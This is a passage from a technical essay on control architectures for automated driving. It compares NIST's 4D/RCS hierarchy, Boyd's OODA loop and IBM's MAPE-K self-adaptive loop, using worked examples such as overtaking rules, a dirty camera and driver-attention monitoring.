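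Suppose the software predicts that a car 1.8 metres wide will be 40 metres ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the car should be 45 pixels wide in the image, but the camera measures 46. At that distance, one extra pixel of width means the car is about 0.9 metres closer. If the filter gives the measurement a weight of one half, it moves the estimate to about 39.6 metres. If the next few images also show the car slightly wider than predicted, the filter also raises its estimate of how fast the car is approaching.

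Comparing measurements with predictions wasn't new to RCS, since NASREM's sensory processing also did it. Dickmanns contributed the models of motion and perspective that turn an error of one pixel into a correction in metres and metres per second. They also let the system keep estimating an object's position briefly when the view is poor. In 1996, the Munich software ran this loop for up to 16 objects, 20 times a second. It estimated only whole objects, mostly simple ones made of vertical and horizontal edges. 4D/RCS extends the method to every level of sensory processing, from pixels to groups of objects.

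Relying so heavily on expectations can cause the software to miss unexpected objects. The Munich software saved scarce computing power by using its predictions to mask out parts of the image that were of no interest, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may well appear in one of those parts. 4D/RCS has some protection against this, since features that match no prediction can prompt a new hypothesis, and a poor match widens the area under examination. However, both remedies work only if the software processes the relevant pixels.

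### What the Demo III vehicles did

The Army's experimental unmanned vehicles carried a laser scanner, stereo and infrared cameras, a colour camera, a radar that could penetrate vegetation, satellite positioning and inertial navigation. According to Lacaze, Murphy and DelGiono, their controller had to guide them around obstacles and across highly unstructured outdoor terrain. Soldiers gave high-level commands, and the software refined these using elevation maps with a 30-metre grid and the vehicle's own sensors. The vehicles planned and replanned their route, their speed and where to point their cameras.

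AFCEA's *Robotic Vehicles Scout Out Future* describes how the operator chose a route on a laptop using several map options. The vehicle turned the route into a high-level plan, then adjusted the plan as its sensors found obstacles. The speed limit was 32 km/h by day and 16 km/h after dark.

Albus and colleagues report that by 2002 very little of the architecture existed at the section level or above. Behaviour generation was the most complete part, with real-time planning at the vehicle level and the three levels below it. The world model consisted mainly of elevation maps whose cells had labels such as road, grass, water or obstacle, plus values for slope and roughness. The developers had done little to group pixels into objects or signals into events, had not represented any significant relationships between objects, and had only begun work on moving objects.

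The vehicles that 4D/RCS was written for therefore largely lacked the parts that Dickmanns had inspired. His method tracks objects through time, while the Demo III world model was mostly a labelled map of the ground. Such a map suits a vehicle crossing empty country, where the main dangers are ditches, trees and rocks, but it is a poor basis for driving in traffic.

Lacaze and colleagues report that Army soldiers tested the vehicles thoroughly in scouting scenarios. Albus and colleagues call the result a "great success" and conclude that the architecture is fundamentally sound. Their conclusion doesn't include distances or how often an operator had to step in, so it doesn't show how reliable the vehicles were. Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle* gives such figures for a later military programme, RACER. The RACER teams completed more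 than 55 driverless runs of about 4 to 11 miles each in the Mojave Desert, with a safety operator following in another vehicle. These figures don't bear directly on 4D/RCS, but they are the kind of measurement that a claim of success needs.

Demo III is still better evidence for layered planning than NIST's highway test of the early 1990s. In Demo III, four levels planned together in real time on real terrain, while lane following in the highway test used only the two lowest levels. Neither project tested how a vehicle chooses manoeuvres among other road users.

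### From an overtaking manoeuvre to a camera's resolution

NIST turned to public roads in a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Barbera, Horst and colleagues (2004), in *Task Analysis of Autonomous On-road Driving*, used the 4D/RCS method to work out what a driving system has to do. Horst, Barbera and colleagues, in *Identifying Sensory Processing Requirements for an On-Road Driving Application of 4D/RCS*, set out the method in five steps:

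1. Break the driving task down into subtasks, with help from expert drivers.
2. Group the subtasks into control modules.
3. Write a table of rules for each subtask.
4. List what the world model must contain for the system to apply those rules.
5. Work out what the sensors must measure, how accurately and from how far away.

For a single car, the first two steps produced six layers. The top layer manages the destination, and those below it handle route segments, driving behaviours such as overtaking, elementary manoeuvres such as a lane change, the vehicle's trajectory, and finally steering and speed. Demo III used only four levels within a vehicle. The template evidently doesn't fix the number of control loops a vehicle needs, since even engineers from the institute that developed it arrived at different numbers.

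Barbera, Horst and colleagues, in *Developing World Model Data Specifications as Metrics for Sensory Processing*, work through the example of overtaking on a two-lane road. These are the rules for the manoeuvre:

| Current state | Condition | Next state | Command to the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | There is a new plan to overtake | 1 | Follow the lane |
| 1 | Conditions are good for passing | 2 | Change to the left lane |
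| 2 | Conditions are still good, and the car is in the passing lane | 3 | Follow the lane |
| 3 | The car is clear of the other vehicle and has room to return | 4 | Change to the right lane |
| 4 | The car is back in its lane | Done | Follow the lane |

Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether "conditions are good" for passing. Passing must be legal, the weather and road surface must be suitable, and the situation must be safe in front, behind and in the oncoming lane. These requirements break down into more than two dozen conditions. For example, there must be no junction, tunnel, toll booth or railway crossing in the passing zone, no hill or bend that blocks the view, no school bus about to stop, and no sign that the driver in front is about to turn left.

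Each condition requires particular objects in the world model. To rule out a railway crossing, the system has to look for tracks, lights, a gate, a train, or the crossed boards that mark a crossing in the United States. The sign's nine-inch dimension covers only 0.07 degrees at 600 feet, so the camera has to resolve at least that angle. This testable sensor requirement comes directly from the decision to overtake.

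Following a lane on a highway requires much less sensing. The system needs the position, speed and direction of large objects nearby, their brake lights and turn signals, and the lane markings, but it hardly needs to read signs or recognize distant objects. Barbera and colleagues concluded that sensing requirements make sense only for a given task, and they doubted that any sensor system of the time could meet those for overtaking. Horst and colleagues repeated this doubt in 2006.

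### The case for 4D/RCS

This chain from task to sensor is arguably the best reason to use 4D/RCS for a car. A safety engineer can trace a camera's resolution back to the manoeuvre that requires it, or check whether the sensors are good enough for a given manoeuvre. Barbera and colleagues add that an expert driver can read the task tree and point out its errors, because it keeps the form of the expert's own account. A rule that needs changing is also easy to find, since it sits in a short table with other rules for the same activity.

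Every node follows the same generic cycle of reading its inputs, computing, writing its outputs and waiting for the next trigger, so developers can write the timing, communication and diagnostic code once and reuse it at every level. As in NASREM, they can also upgrade modules separately. Correcting errors at the lowest level that can handle them keeps responses fast and leaves the higher levels free to plan.

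*Intelligent Vehicle Systems* (Madhavan, Messina and Albus, 2006) is the developers' fullest account of the research that followed. Its catalogue summary describes the architecture as successful in guiding the development of autonomous vehicles, and lists six chapters on research and algorithms for its parts. The book shows sustained work by people who used the design, but it is not an independent assessment, since Messina and Albus helped write the 2002 version.

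### Soldiers and strangers

Albus and colleagues modelled 4D/RCS on the army's chain of command. Each node corresponds to a unit, takes orders from one superior and gives orders to its subordinates. A vehicle carries copies of its superiors' nodes so that, if it loses radio contact, it can estimate what they would have ordered. A robotaxi that loses its connection to the dispatch centre might benefit from something similar, but a private car has no superior other than the person who chose the destination.

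Other road users fit this structure badly because they are neither subordinates nor enemies. A car has to coordinate with them through signals, habits and traffic law rather than orders. The sample commands for Demo III include driving in a given lane, following a vehicle at a set distance and hiding from the enemy, but not overtaking or giving way. This is a flaw in the vocabulary more than in the node, as the on-road analysis shows by replacing the military commands with civilian ones, though somebody has to write all the new rules.

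### Rules that somebody has to write

Horst and colleagues defend that work as unavoidable. They say developers have to obtain all the task knowledge from experts and translate it into code, and "there are no short cuts or silver bullets". They argue that even a learning algorithm requires its developer to understand the task completely, and more fully than a hand-written program does. As evidence, they say that every successful complex system they know of came from painstaking design. That is a fair summary of experience up to 2006, but we can't determine what a learned system would need from experience with hand-designed ones.

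The overtaking table illustrates the risk because it has no rule for abandoning the manoeuvre. If an oncoming lorry appears when the car is already in the left lane, the only rule for that state applies once the car has cleared the other vehicle and has room to return. The table is an example in a paper, and a working system would surely have more rules, and perhaps an emergency action in the executor. But someone still has to think of each missing case, and more than two dozen conditions for one manoeuvre suggest that there are many.

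The architecture is less strict than this method. Albus and colleagues allow a system to acquire task knowledge through learning and to refine its control laws from experience. A developer could replace the table for overtaking with a trained policy and keep the node's interfaces. That would make it harder to trace a manoeuvre to the sensors it requires, since a trained policy has no list of the conditions it depends on.

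### The unbuilt levels

The levels above the single vehicle remained a research topic after Demo III, though this gap hardly matters for a private car. Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff (2004), in *Progress and Prospects for Collaborative Tactical Behaviors*, describe how teams of ground and air vehicles could share knowledge of their commanders, peers and enemies, and offer an architecture and a design method for doing so.

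The gaps in the world model matter far more. The rules for passing depend on whether the vehicle in front is slowing to turn left, whether a cyclist is in the passing zone, and whether an approaching car will arrive too soon. These conditions all involve moving objects and the relationships between them, which the Demo III world model of 2002 had barely begun to represent.

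## OODA: Boyd's decision loop as a model of the driver

The central step in John Boyd's OODA loop is making sense of a changing situation, which the Demo III vehicles could barely do. OODA gives a designer far less detail than 4D/RCS, and how useful it is for driving depends heavily on which version of the loop the designer has seen.

### The circle and the full loop

The familiar version of OODA is a loop of four steps. A pilot observes the situation, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do, acts, and then observes the result. This version is little more than sense-plan-act with an added step for interpretation.

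Boyd used the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but didn't define the loop in writing, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas. As late as 1989 he described it as four steps in a line. He then sketched a much richer version for his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, on the same site, dates the sketch to 28 June 1995, though engineers usually cite the briefing as a 1996 work.

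Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, an edited collection, reproduces the full figure. Orientation is the most crowded part. It contains cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means taking ideas apart and recombining them. Boyd also labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test. Eight paths connect the stages. Suppose a driver on a residential street sees a ball roll out from between two parked cars:

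| From | To | Boyd's label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Orientation | Feed forward | The driver sees the ball and realizes that a child may follow |
| Orientation | Decision | Feed forward | The driver considers whether to stop or steer around it |
| Decision | Action | Feed forward | The driver chooses to stop and brakes harder |
| Action | Observation, through the surroundings | Unfolding interaction with environment | The driver behind brakes too |
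| Orientation | Observation | Implicit guidance and control | The driver's eyes go to the gap between the parked cars |
| Orientation | Action | Implicit guidance and control | The driver's foot moves to the brake before the driver has weighed any options |
| Decision | Observation | Feedback | Having chosen to stop, the driver checks the mirror |
| Action | Observation | Feedback | The driver feels the brakes grip |

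The simple circle keeps only the first four paths. Without the other four, observation looks passive, and every action has to wait for a decision. In the full loop, a driver's existing beliefs affect what they see. A driver who expects only cars at a junction may look straight at a motorcycle and not notice it. All the feedback returns to observation, so changes to those beliefs also start there.

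### The case for OODA in a car

The best argument for OODA is the prominence it gives to interpretation. A perception system could report the ball's position, size and speed perfectly, and a planner could still treat it as a small object that is harmless to hit, missing the danger it implies. 4D/RCS can represent that danger too, but it spreads the interpretation across sensory processing, world modelling and value judgment. OODA makes interpretation a single stage and lists what that stage draws on, including past experience, culture and genes. In a car, traffic rules, maps and training data play a role roughly similar to that of culture and genes.

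Implicit guidance also accounts for practised reactions. Experienced drivers do much of their driving without conscious decisions, which Rasmussen classes as skilled behaviour. Boyd's path to action starts at orientation rather than at perception, where the low-latency shortcut of Ulbrich and colleagues starts, so the reaction can suit the context. A driver might brake for a ball near a school but not for a plastic bag on a motorway. However, the reaction fails if interpretation fails. A car that relied on this path alone might not brake for an object it couldn't identify, so it would still need a cruder path for emergencies.

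The loop also describes what a human driver does, which helps engineers who have to automate that work. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) uses the four stages to organize research on human behaviour. It puts theories of perception under observe, theories of cognition and prediction under orient, theories of choice under decide, and the execution of plans under act. This is a convenient way to list the driver's work, but the survey uses the simple form of the loop and doesn't test whether people think in these stages.

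### Where the driver ends and the truck begins

In 2016, Mohan and colleagues at KTH and Scania used OODA for a more practical purpose. Most published prototypes were ordinary vehicles with added automation and a person ready to take over, so their designers had treated the vehicle as a mere tool. A truck maker can't do that in a driverless product. *Challenges in Architecting Fully Automated Driving* therefore divides the truck into its existing platform and an added "autonomous driving intelligence" (ADI). Mohan later described the ADI as filling roughly the human driver's role.

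The ADI does all the orienting and deciding. It shares observing with the platform, since either can contain sensors. They also share acting, but the ADI always sets the high-level goals for the actuators.

The platform has three control layers. The lowest controls individual actuator systems, such as the brakes. The middle layer controls the vehicle's motion, using sensors that measure the vehicle itself. The top layer contains driver-assistance functions, which also use sensors that detect the surroundings. For example, adaptive cruise control in the top layer uses radar and sends commands to the ordinary cruise controller in the middle layer, which commands the engine and brakes.

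The team considered five ways to connect the ADI to this platform:

| Design | How the ADI connects | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot driver | A robot in the driver's seat works the pedals and other controls, with no electrical connection | The platform stays as it is | The robot needs its own sensors for smoke, vibration or a flat tyre |
| Electrical interface | It uses the platform functions that a driver could use | Other companies could supply the ADI if makers standardize the interface | Functions such as cruise control switch themselves off when they detect a fault |
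| Deep integration | It bypasses driver assistance and commands the motion layer, but not single actuators | Finer control | The platform reveals too little about its faults |
| Distributed | Engineers spread it through the platform and modify components as needed | The truck can keep driving after some faults | More variants and testing in the short term |
| Clean slate | Engineers design the whole truck for automation | The fewest unnecessary dependencies | An established maker has to maintain two platforms for years |

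Mohan and colleagues conclude that the first three designs look attractive because they keep the ADI separate, but hide so much complexity that they may be unsuitable for a safe, fully automated truck. They expect deeper integration to be unavoidable in the long run. Project participants rated the designs from 1 to 5 on 11 factors, including cost, security and ease of verification. By these ratings, deep integration was the most feasible way to keep the platform unchanged, and the distributed design was the most feasible way to modify it. These are expert opinions from one project, not measurements from trucks built to each of the five designs.

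OODA shaped the definition of the ADI but contributed little to the five designs. The designs differ mainly in how the ADI and the platform share observing and acting. Boyd's loop has no rule for dividing a stage between two systems, so the team had to take its layers from existing trucks.

The distributed design also blurs the original boundary. In the team's example, the ADI becomes a hierarchy of partly independent nodes, and each tier passes upward only the information the tier above needs. Selecting this information is a form of orientation, so some interpretation now happens inside the platform. This hierarchy looks much more like 4D/RCS than a single OODA loop.

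### Robots, drones and security

The loop had more influence on a design for teams of robots that communicate by radio. These robots have to plan both where to go and how to transmit, and each choice affects the other, because a robot that drives behind a wall may lose its signal. *Joint Communication-Motion Planning in Wireless-Connected Robotic Networks* (2015) models motion control as one OODA loop and an adaptive radio as another. The radio measures its electromagnetic environment in the observe step, then adjusts its settings to suit the mission. Engineers traditionally built the two loops separately, but this architecture uses their common OODA form to connect them.

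OODA also shaped a design for drone swarms. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (2026) first assigns a single drone's functions to the four stages and notes that the stages can overlap. For example, orienting may involve some deciding, and deciding may require observing again. The paper finds that a single loop doesn't apply directly to a swarm in a complex environment, so it proposes a hierarchy of loops.

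*Vehicle Guidance and Tracking Systems* (2022), by contrast, uses the loop only to describe the process. It explains the four steps in general terms, with examples from fighter pilots and everyday life, and doesn't derive a vehicle's components from them.

OODA also appears in security research that isn't specific to cars. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) maps its stages to measurement, estimation, decision and actuation in systems that combine computers with physical machinery. The aim is to respond to an attack while it is happening, rather than rely only on protections fixed in advance. OODA provides the structure, but the methods for choosing a response come from control theory.

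*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) uses the loop to locate a weakness in AI agents, which have to act on observations they can't trust. The article calls for new ways to protect the integrity of input, processing and output. An automated car would face a similar problem if someone put up a fake road sign. It would interpret the sign correctly, choose a sensible response and still do the wrong thing, and a faster loop would only make it do so sooner.

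However, OODA's four stages leave out too much for a security engineer, since an attacker could alter a message between observation and orientation without touching either stage. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) makes the same objection to sense-plan-act, which it says doesn't show important places where an attacker could strike. Its own diagram adds the middleware, the software that carries data from the sensors to the driving algorithms.

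### What a builder still has to supply

Boyd's loop doesn't specify what data pass between its stages, so two teams could both follow it and build parts that don't work together. NASREM's standard interfaces address this problem. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) partly fills the gap in Boyd's loop by giving the stages inputs and outputs. Observation, for example, takes in data about the world, the observing conditions and internal guidance, and produces observations. A car's engineers would still have to agree on units, formats, update rates and measures of uncertainty.

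The loop has no timings either, whereas 4D/RCS gives every level a replanning interval and a planning horizon. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) criticizes OODA as a model for military command because it neglects planning, exit criteria and system delays, and so overemphasizes speed. All three omissions matter in a car. A driver who pulls out to overtake needs a rule for when to give up, and a controller that ignores the delay before the brakes respond will brake too late. The paper cites Berndt Brehmer's Dynamic OODA loop, a version revised for commanders, as a fix.

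Levels are easier to add to OODA. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) describes loops nested inside other loops. In its combat example, the smallest loop controls a close-range weapon. A designer could likewise put a steering loop inside a lane-change loop, and the lane-change loop inside one for the whole journey. But OODA doesn't specify how many loops to use or what each should pass to the next, questions that a hierarchy such as 4D/RCS tries to answer.

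Fault handling is the most serious gap. Because Boyd treats each decision as a hypothesis and each action as a test, a mistaken belief should eventually produce a surprising result that the driver can observe and learn from. This works when the test is safe, such as braking gently to find out whether a road is icy. A driver can't safely pull into the oncoming lane to check that it is empty. Learning from the result also relies on accurate observation. If a camera freezes on an image of an empty road, the feedback may keep confirming that the road is clear. The loop has no separate check on the sensors and no fallback such as a minimal risk condition.

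### Outpacing an opponent

According to *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, each side in a conflict tries to shorten its own loop and lengthen the enemy's. *Vehicle Guidance and Tracking Systems* adds that a side that acts faster than its opponent seems unpredictable and forces the opponent to start observing again.

In Boyd's model, a pilot gains an advantage by changing the situation faster than an opponent can respond, but drivers mostly need to help each other respond. When two cars merge into one lane, each driver benefits if the other understands the situation quickly. Turn signals and brake lights exist to shorten other drivers' decision loops. A car that changed speed every time a neighbouring driver began to respond would be dangerous, even though it would succeed by Boyd's standard.

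Defenders of OODA reply that the loop doesn't require an enemy. Blaha argues in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* that it helps people get inside the decision-making of another agent, "either cooperative or adversarial", and proposes a loop for machines that work with people. In the 2018 reference model for situation awareness, one agent's observations can likewise include what another agent observes, how it orients, and what it decides and does. At a junction, a car could use this to estimate whether a pedestrian has seen it. The radio-linked robots also show that engineers can use OODA for a cooperative system.

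This reply is convincing for the loop itself, and Boyd's figure supports it, since its labels mention circumstances and the environment but never an opponent. But the reply doesn't justify the advice to be faster and less predictable than everyone else. A car has to respond before a child reaches its path, but that deadline depends on distance and braking performance, not on how quickly other drivers think. Boyd's competitive aim fits driving only where the car has a real opponent, such as an attacker feeding false signals to its sensors.

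## MAPE-K: a loop that adapts the driving software

Boyd's loop has no separate check on its own sensors, but MAPE-K can provide one. The MAPE-K loop monitors software and changes that software's settings or structure when something goes wrong. In a car, it could lower the speed limit and stop relying on a bad camera without containing any rules about steering.

### IBM's plan for computers that repair themselves

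In October 2001, IBM warned in a manifesto that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that would manage themselves according to goals that administrators set. The word "autonomic" refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. An autonomic computing system would configure itself, tune its own performance, repair faults, and defend itself against attacks and cascading failures.

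Self-healing is the most important of these aims for a driverless car. Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, describe a self-healing system as one that detects a failed component, takes it offline, fixes or isolates it, and brings the repaired part or a replacement into service without disturbing the application. A data centre can keep spare servers for this, but a car can't replace a cracked lens on the motorway, so healing in a car mostly means carrying on safely with whatever still works.

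In April 2003, IBM announced a blueprint for autonomic computing, a set of technical guidelines to help products from different suppliers work together. NASREM's standard interfaces had much the same purpose.

### The managed system and the managing system

Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, divides a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system interacts with the outside world and does the job it was built for. The managing system is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes how the managed system does its job. In a car, the managed system might be all the software for perception, planning and control. The managing system would then keep that software able to drive the car.

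MAPE-K describes the managing system. It has four stages, and IBM (2004) specifies what passes between them:

| Stage | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects events and measurements, and looks for patterns in them | A symptom |
| Analyse | Decides whether the managed system needs to change | The change it needs |
| Plan | Creates or selects the steps that will make the change | A plan |
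| Execute | Carries out the plan | Commands to the managed system |

The K is the knowledge that all four stages share. It includes known symptoms, models of the managed system, and policies that describe what the system should achieve. In Telford's *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (2004), an IBM presentation, each policy has four parts: what it applies to, when it applies, how much it is worth to the business, and what to do. In one example, for servers of a certain type, the manager restarts an application if it stops while a particular service is running. The policy's business value of 10 lets the manager weigh it against other policies.

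For Telford, a "sensor" is any means of reading the managed system's state, including logs, configuration files and notifications. An "effector" is any means of changing that state, such as a command or a new setting. If the loop manages the driving software, the car's front camera is part of the managed system, not one of the loop's sensors. The loop's sensor might be the camera's error log, and its effector might be the planner's maximum speed setting rather than the brakes.

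### One cycle with a dirty camera

Suppose a car is driving at 100 km/h when road salt starts to build up on its front camera. Its fusion software combines data from the camera, a radar and a laser scanner into one list of objects. Normally the car can reliably detect a stopped vehicle 120 metres ahead. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow IBM's description.

The monitor stage compares the camera's detections with those of the other sensors. The camera normally misses 2% of the vehicles that both radar and laser detect. Over the last two seconds it has missed 30%, and image contrast has fallen. The knowledge base lists this combination as a symptom of a dirty lens.

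The analyse stage works out whether the symptom matters. According to the knowledge base, a dirty lens cuts the reliable detection range to 50 metres in the current fusion mode. The distance the car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes and $a$ is its deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs about 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If it detected a stopped vehicle only 50 metres ahead, it would brake but still hit it, so the system has to change.

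The plan stage compares the options. If the fusion mode stays the same, the car has to slow to 72 km/h to be able to stop within 50 metres. A different fusion mode gives more weight to radar and laser and has a reliable range of 70 metres with a dirty camera. In that mode the car could drive at 80 km/h and stop in about 60 metres, leaving a margin of 10. The planner selects this option because it delays the journey less and is less surprising to drivers behind.

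The execute stage switches the fusion mode between sensor frames, so that the software never combines data from both modes, and then lowers the planner's maximum speed. The driving software slows the car as it would for a speed limit sign. The next cycle checks whether the new mode performs as expected. If the camera gets worse, the loop can lower the maximum speed again or request a minimal risk condition.

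This cycle doesn't steer the car or choose a lane. The planner needs its new speed limit but no information about the dirty camera.

### The case for a manager over the driving system

Kephart and Chess designed this arrangement to work with existing products. Their managed element is essentially an ordinary system, even a large legacy one, which engineers may adapt so that the manager can monitor and control it. A car maker could therefore add a manager without rewriting its driving software, and develop and test the two separately. But the manager can respond only to what the driving software exposes. The Scania project ran into this problem when it considered commanding a truck's existing motion controllers, which exposed too little about their faults.

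A manager also takes more into account than any single driving function does. A lane-keeping controller has no basis for trading its own accuracy against passenger comfort or battery charge. Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning*, consider such trade-offs a strength of MAPE and argue that ordinary control theory is better at holding a quantity at a set value despite disturbances. They therefore put one MAPE loop over several fast controllers. The controllers correct small disturbances, and when that isn't enough, the loop changes their targets or reconfigures the system.

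They tested this with a simulated cloud application in which three controllers allocated computing capacity. Each controller also reported how much more capacity it needed:

$$\text{need} = \frac{\text{desired} - \text{available}}{\text{available}}$$

A controller that needs 12 units but can have at most 10 reports a need of 0.2. A brief peak in this value indicates a temporary surge in demand, while a sustained rise signals the upper layer to add capacity. In the simulation, the controllers handled temporary overloads better with the MAPE layer than without it.

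The same signal could be useful in a car. A gust of wind may briefly require more steering than the controller is allowed to apply, but if that need lasts for a minute, the car may have a soft tyre. The simulation didn't include a vehicle, so this is only a plausible extension.

Managers can also manage other managers. Telford describes "orchestrating" managers that turn business goals into targets for the managers below them. A robotaxi company could use an orchestrating manager to switch every car in a city to its winter settings. Engineers have applied related ideas to run-time safety managers and to self-adaptive architectures for a highway pilot.

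The strongest endorsement comes from *Autonomic Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review from Ulster University. It examines how autonomic computing techniques could help with the problems that still keep autonomous vehicles from the mass market. It concludes that more research is necessary, but that autonomic computing will clearly need to be a central component of these vehicles. This is convincing if it means that a driverless car has to monitor and reconfigure itself, since no driver is there to do it. But a car could do that with a simpler set of fault monitors and fallback modes, so the argument is less convincing for MAPE-K in particular.

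### A loop that keeps the driver ready

A managed system can include a person. At level 3, the car may ask the driver to take over, but people find it very hard to stay attentive while a machine drives. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a MAPE loop designed to keep the driver ready. The loop works alongside an automated lane-keeping system that meets a 2020 UN regulation, which limited such systems to 60 km/h.

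The loop monitors the driver with eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch that measures heart rate and sweating. It also collects data from the car, such as speed and steering angle. In the analyse stage, a neural network called DeepTake predicts whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how soon, and how well they would then drive. These predictions were 96%, 93% and 83% accurate, respectively. The loop combines them with the car's speed to class the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then plans which alerts to use and whether to slow down, and the car's displays, speakers, vibrating devices and speed control carry out the plan.

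Most of the work went into choosing the controller. In the example, the car has two alerts, each on or off, and two speed levels. That makes eight combinations. The controller needs to select one of these in each of 16 situations, since the driver can be semi-attentive or inattentive under each of the eight current combinations. The number of possible controllers is therefore

$$8^{16} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

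Testing them all on drivers is impossible, so Calinescu and colleagues modelled the driver as a continuous-time Markov chain, which moves between attention levels at random, at rates that depend on the alerts and the speed. If the total rate of leaving a level is $R$, the chance of leaving it within time $t$ is $1 - e^{-Rt}$. For example, a driver who loses concentration once every ten minutes on average has a 39% chance of losing it within five.

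A search program then looked for controllers with the best trade-offs between risk, nuisance to the driver and progress with the journey. For each candidate, a model checker calculated all three over a four-hour drive. The search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer. It produced a range of good controllers, so the designer still has to decide how much nuisance to accept for a given reduction in risk.

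These calculations are exact for the model, but the model relies on estimates of the rates at which real drivers lose and regain attention. Calinescu and colleagues note that earlier experiments provide little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. If the rates are wrong, the controller that performs best in the model may perform poorly on the road. In 2021 the analyse stage was still unfinished, and the team had not yet tested the complete loop in its driving simulator.

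The prediction errors are less serious than they look, because the lane-keeping system can still stop the car if the driver fails to respond. But the car would stop in a motorway lane, so preventing even a few of these stops would be worthwhile. Calinescu and colleagues hope to extend the loop to level 2, where the car has no such fallback and a 17% error in predicting how well someone will drive would matter much more.

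### The case for MAPE-K as the driving loop

A designer can also use MAPE-K to drive the vehicle itself. The monitor stage reads the cameras, the analyse stage interprets the scene, the plan stage chooses a movement and the execute stage operates the motors. Weyns and colleagues note that most forms of control include some of these activities, sometimes under names such as sense-plan-act, but that MAPE usually adapts software rather than physical quantities. When used for driving, MAPE-K is close to sense-plan-act with an explicit place for diagnosing problems.

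Including diagnosis in the driving loop is useful when both the fault and the response to it are part of driving. If a robot loses sight of the line it is following, it has to move to find the line again. A separate manager would have to detect the loss, take over the wheels, find the line and hand back control. A single loop can detect the loss and choose a recovery movement in the same cycle, as it would choose any other movement.

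*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) describes a controller of this kind built for a small two-wheeled robot. The robot follows a line painted on the floor, as warehouse robots do, using one camera that measures colour and depth. It has no graphics processor, and the whole loop runs every 50 milliseconds, the same interval at which the primitive level of 4D/RCS replans.

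In each cycle, the monitor stage reads the camera. The analyse stage looks for the line and for obstacles, and estimates how the robot has moved. The plan stage then applies three rules in order of priority:

1. If an obstacle is within 1.4 metres, avoid it.
2. Otherwise, if the line is visible, follow it.
3. If the line has been missing for more than 0.6 seconds, start to recover.

To recover, the robot first turns on the spot for up to two seconds and accepts a wider range of colours as the line. It counts the line as found only after five good frames in a row. If this search fails, it drives back to a position where it recently detected the line and searches again. The shared knowledge stores a trail of these positions for this purpose, along with the line's colour and a model of the floor. After three failed searches, the robot stops.

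Berntzen and colleagues removed the line from the camera's view 119 times on three simulated courses:

| Course | Line losses | Recovered | Median time to recover | Recovered by turning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval | 26 | 20 (76.9%) | 3.48 s | 2 |
| Narrow turns | 49 | 45 (91.8%) | 0.85 s | 24 |
| Triangle | 44 | 38 (86.4%) | 4.27 s | 8 |
| All | 119 | 103 (86.6%) | 3.26 s | 34 |

The robot could often find the line again just by turning on the course with narrow turns, where part of the line tended to stay within the camera's range. On the oval, it nearly always had to drive back. The 16 failures involved stored positions that were too far away, obstacles that kept hiding the line, and errors in the robot's estimate of its own movement.

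These are respectable results for a camera that costs $100–150, but they don't transfer easily to a car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 45 metres in 3.26 seconds, and it can't turn on the spot or reverse along a motorway to find its lane. The tests also ran entirely in simulation, without the motion blur and glare of a real camera.

Berntzen and colleagues put the whole loop inside the control cycle because a separate manager would add too much delay and use too much computing power. They acknowledge that this sacrifices modularity, since engineers can no longer develop and verify the adaptation logic separately. They didn't build a version with a separate manager, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time the design saves. The design also has a weakness that they don't test. If the control program crashes, the recovery logic crashes with it, and no other part of the system can detect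 the failure.

Kephart and Chess suggested that the distinction between manager and managed element might eventually "melt away" and leave fully integrated components. That may suit a web server, but there is good reason to keep the two separate in a car, because the separation lets an engineer show that a fault in the driving software can't disable the part that responds to it.

### No fixed timing

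MAPE-K doesn't specify how quickly the loop should run. In the cloud design of Weyns and colleagues, the MAPE layer makes decisions over minutes, while the controllers below it respond within milliseconds to seconds. The robot completes its loop in 50 milliseconds, over a thousand times faster than that MAPE layer, yet both designs follow the pattern correctly.

In the dirty-camera example, the monitor stage needed two seconds of data to recognize the symptom. If the car then slows gently at 2 m/s², it needs nearly two more seconds to reach a speed from which it can stop within the 70 metres that its sensors cover. For almost four seconds, or about 100 metres, it drives too fast for what it can reliably detect. A faster loop would shorten this period but might misclassify a few seconds of low sun as a dirty lens. Some methods in Mahdavi Hezavehi's review penalize adaptations for the delay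 before they take effect, but MAPE-K doesn't require this.

A manager therefore suits problems that develop over seconds or minutes, such as dirt, rain, overheating or a driver's fading attention. When a child runs into the road, the driving software has to respond without waiting for the manager's diagnosis.

### Who checks the manager

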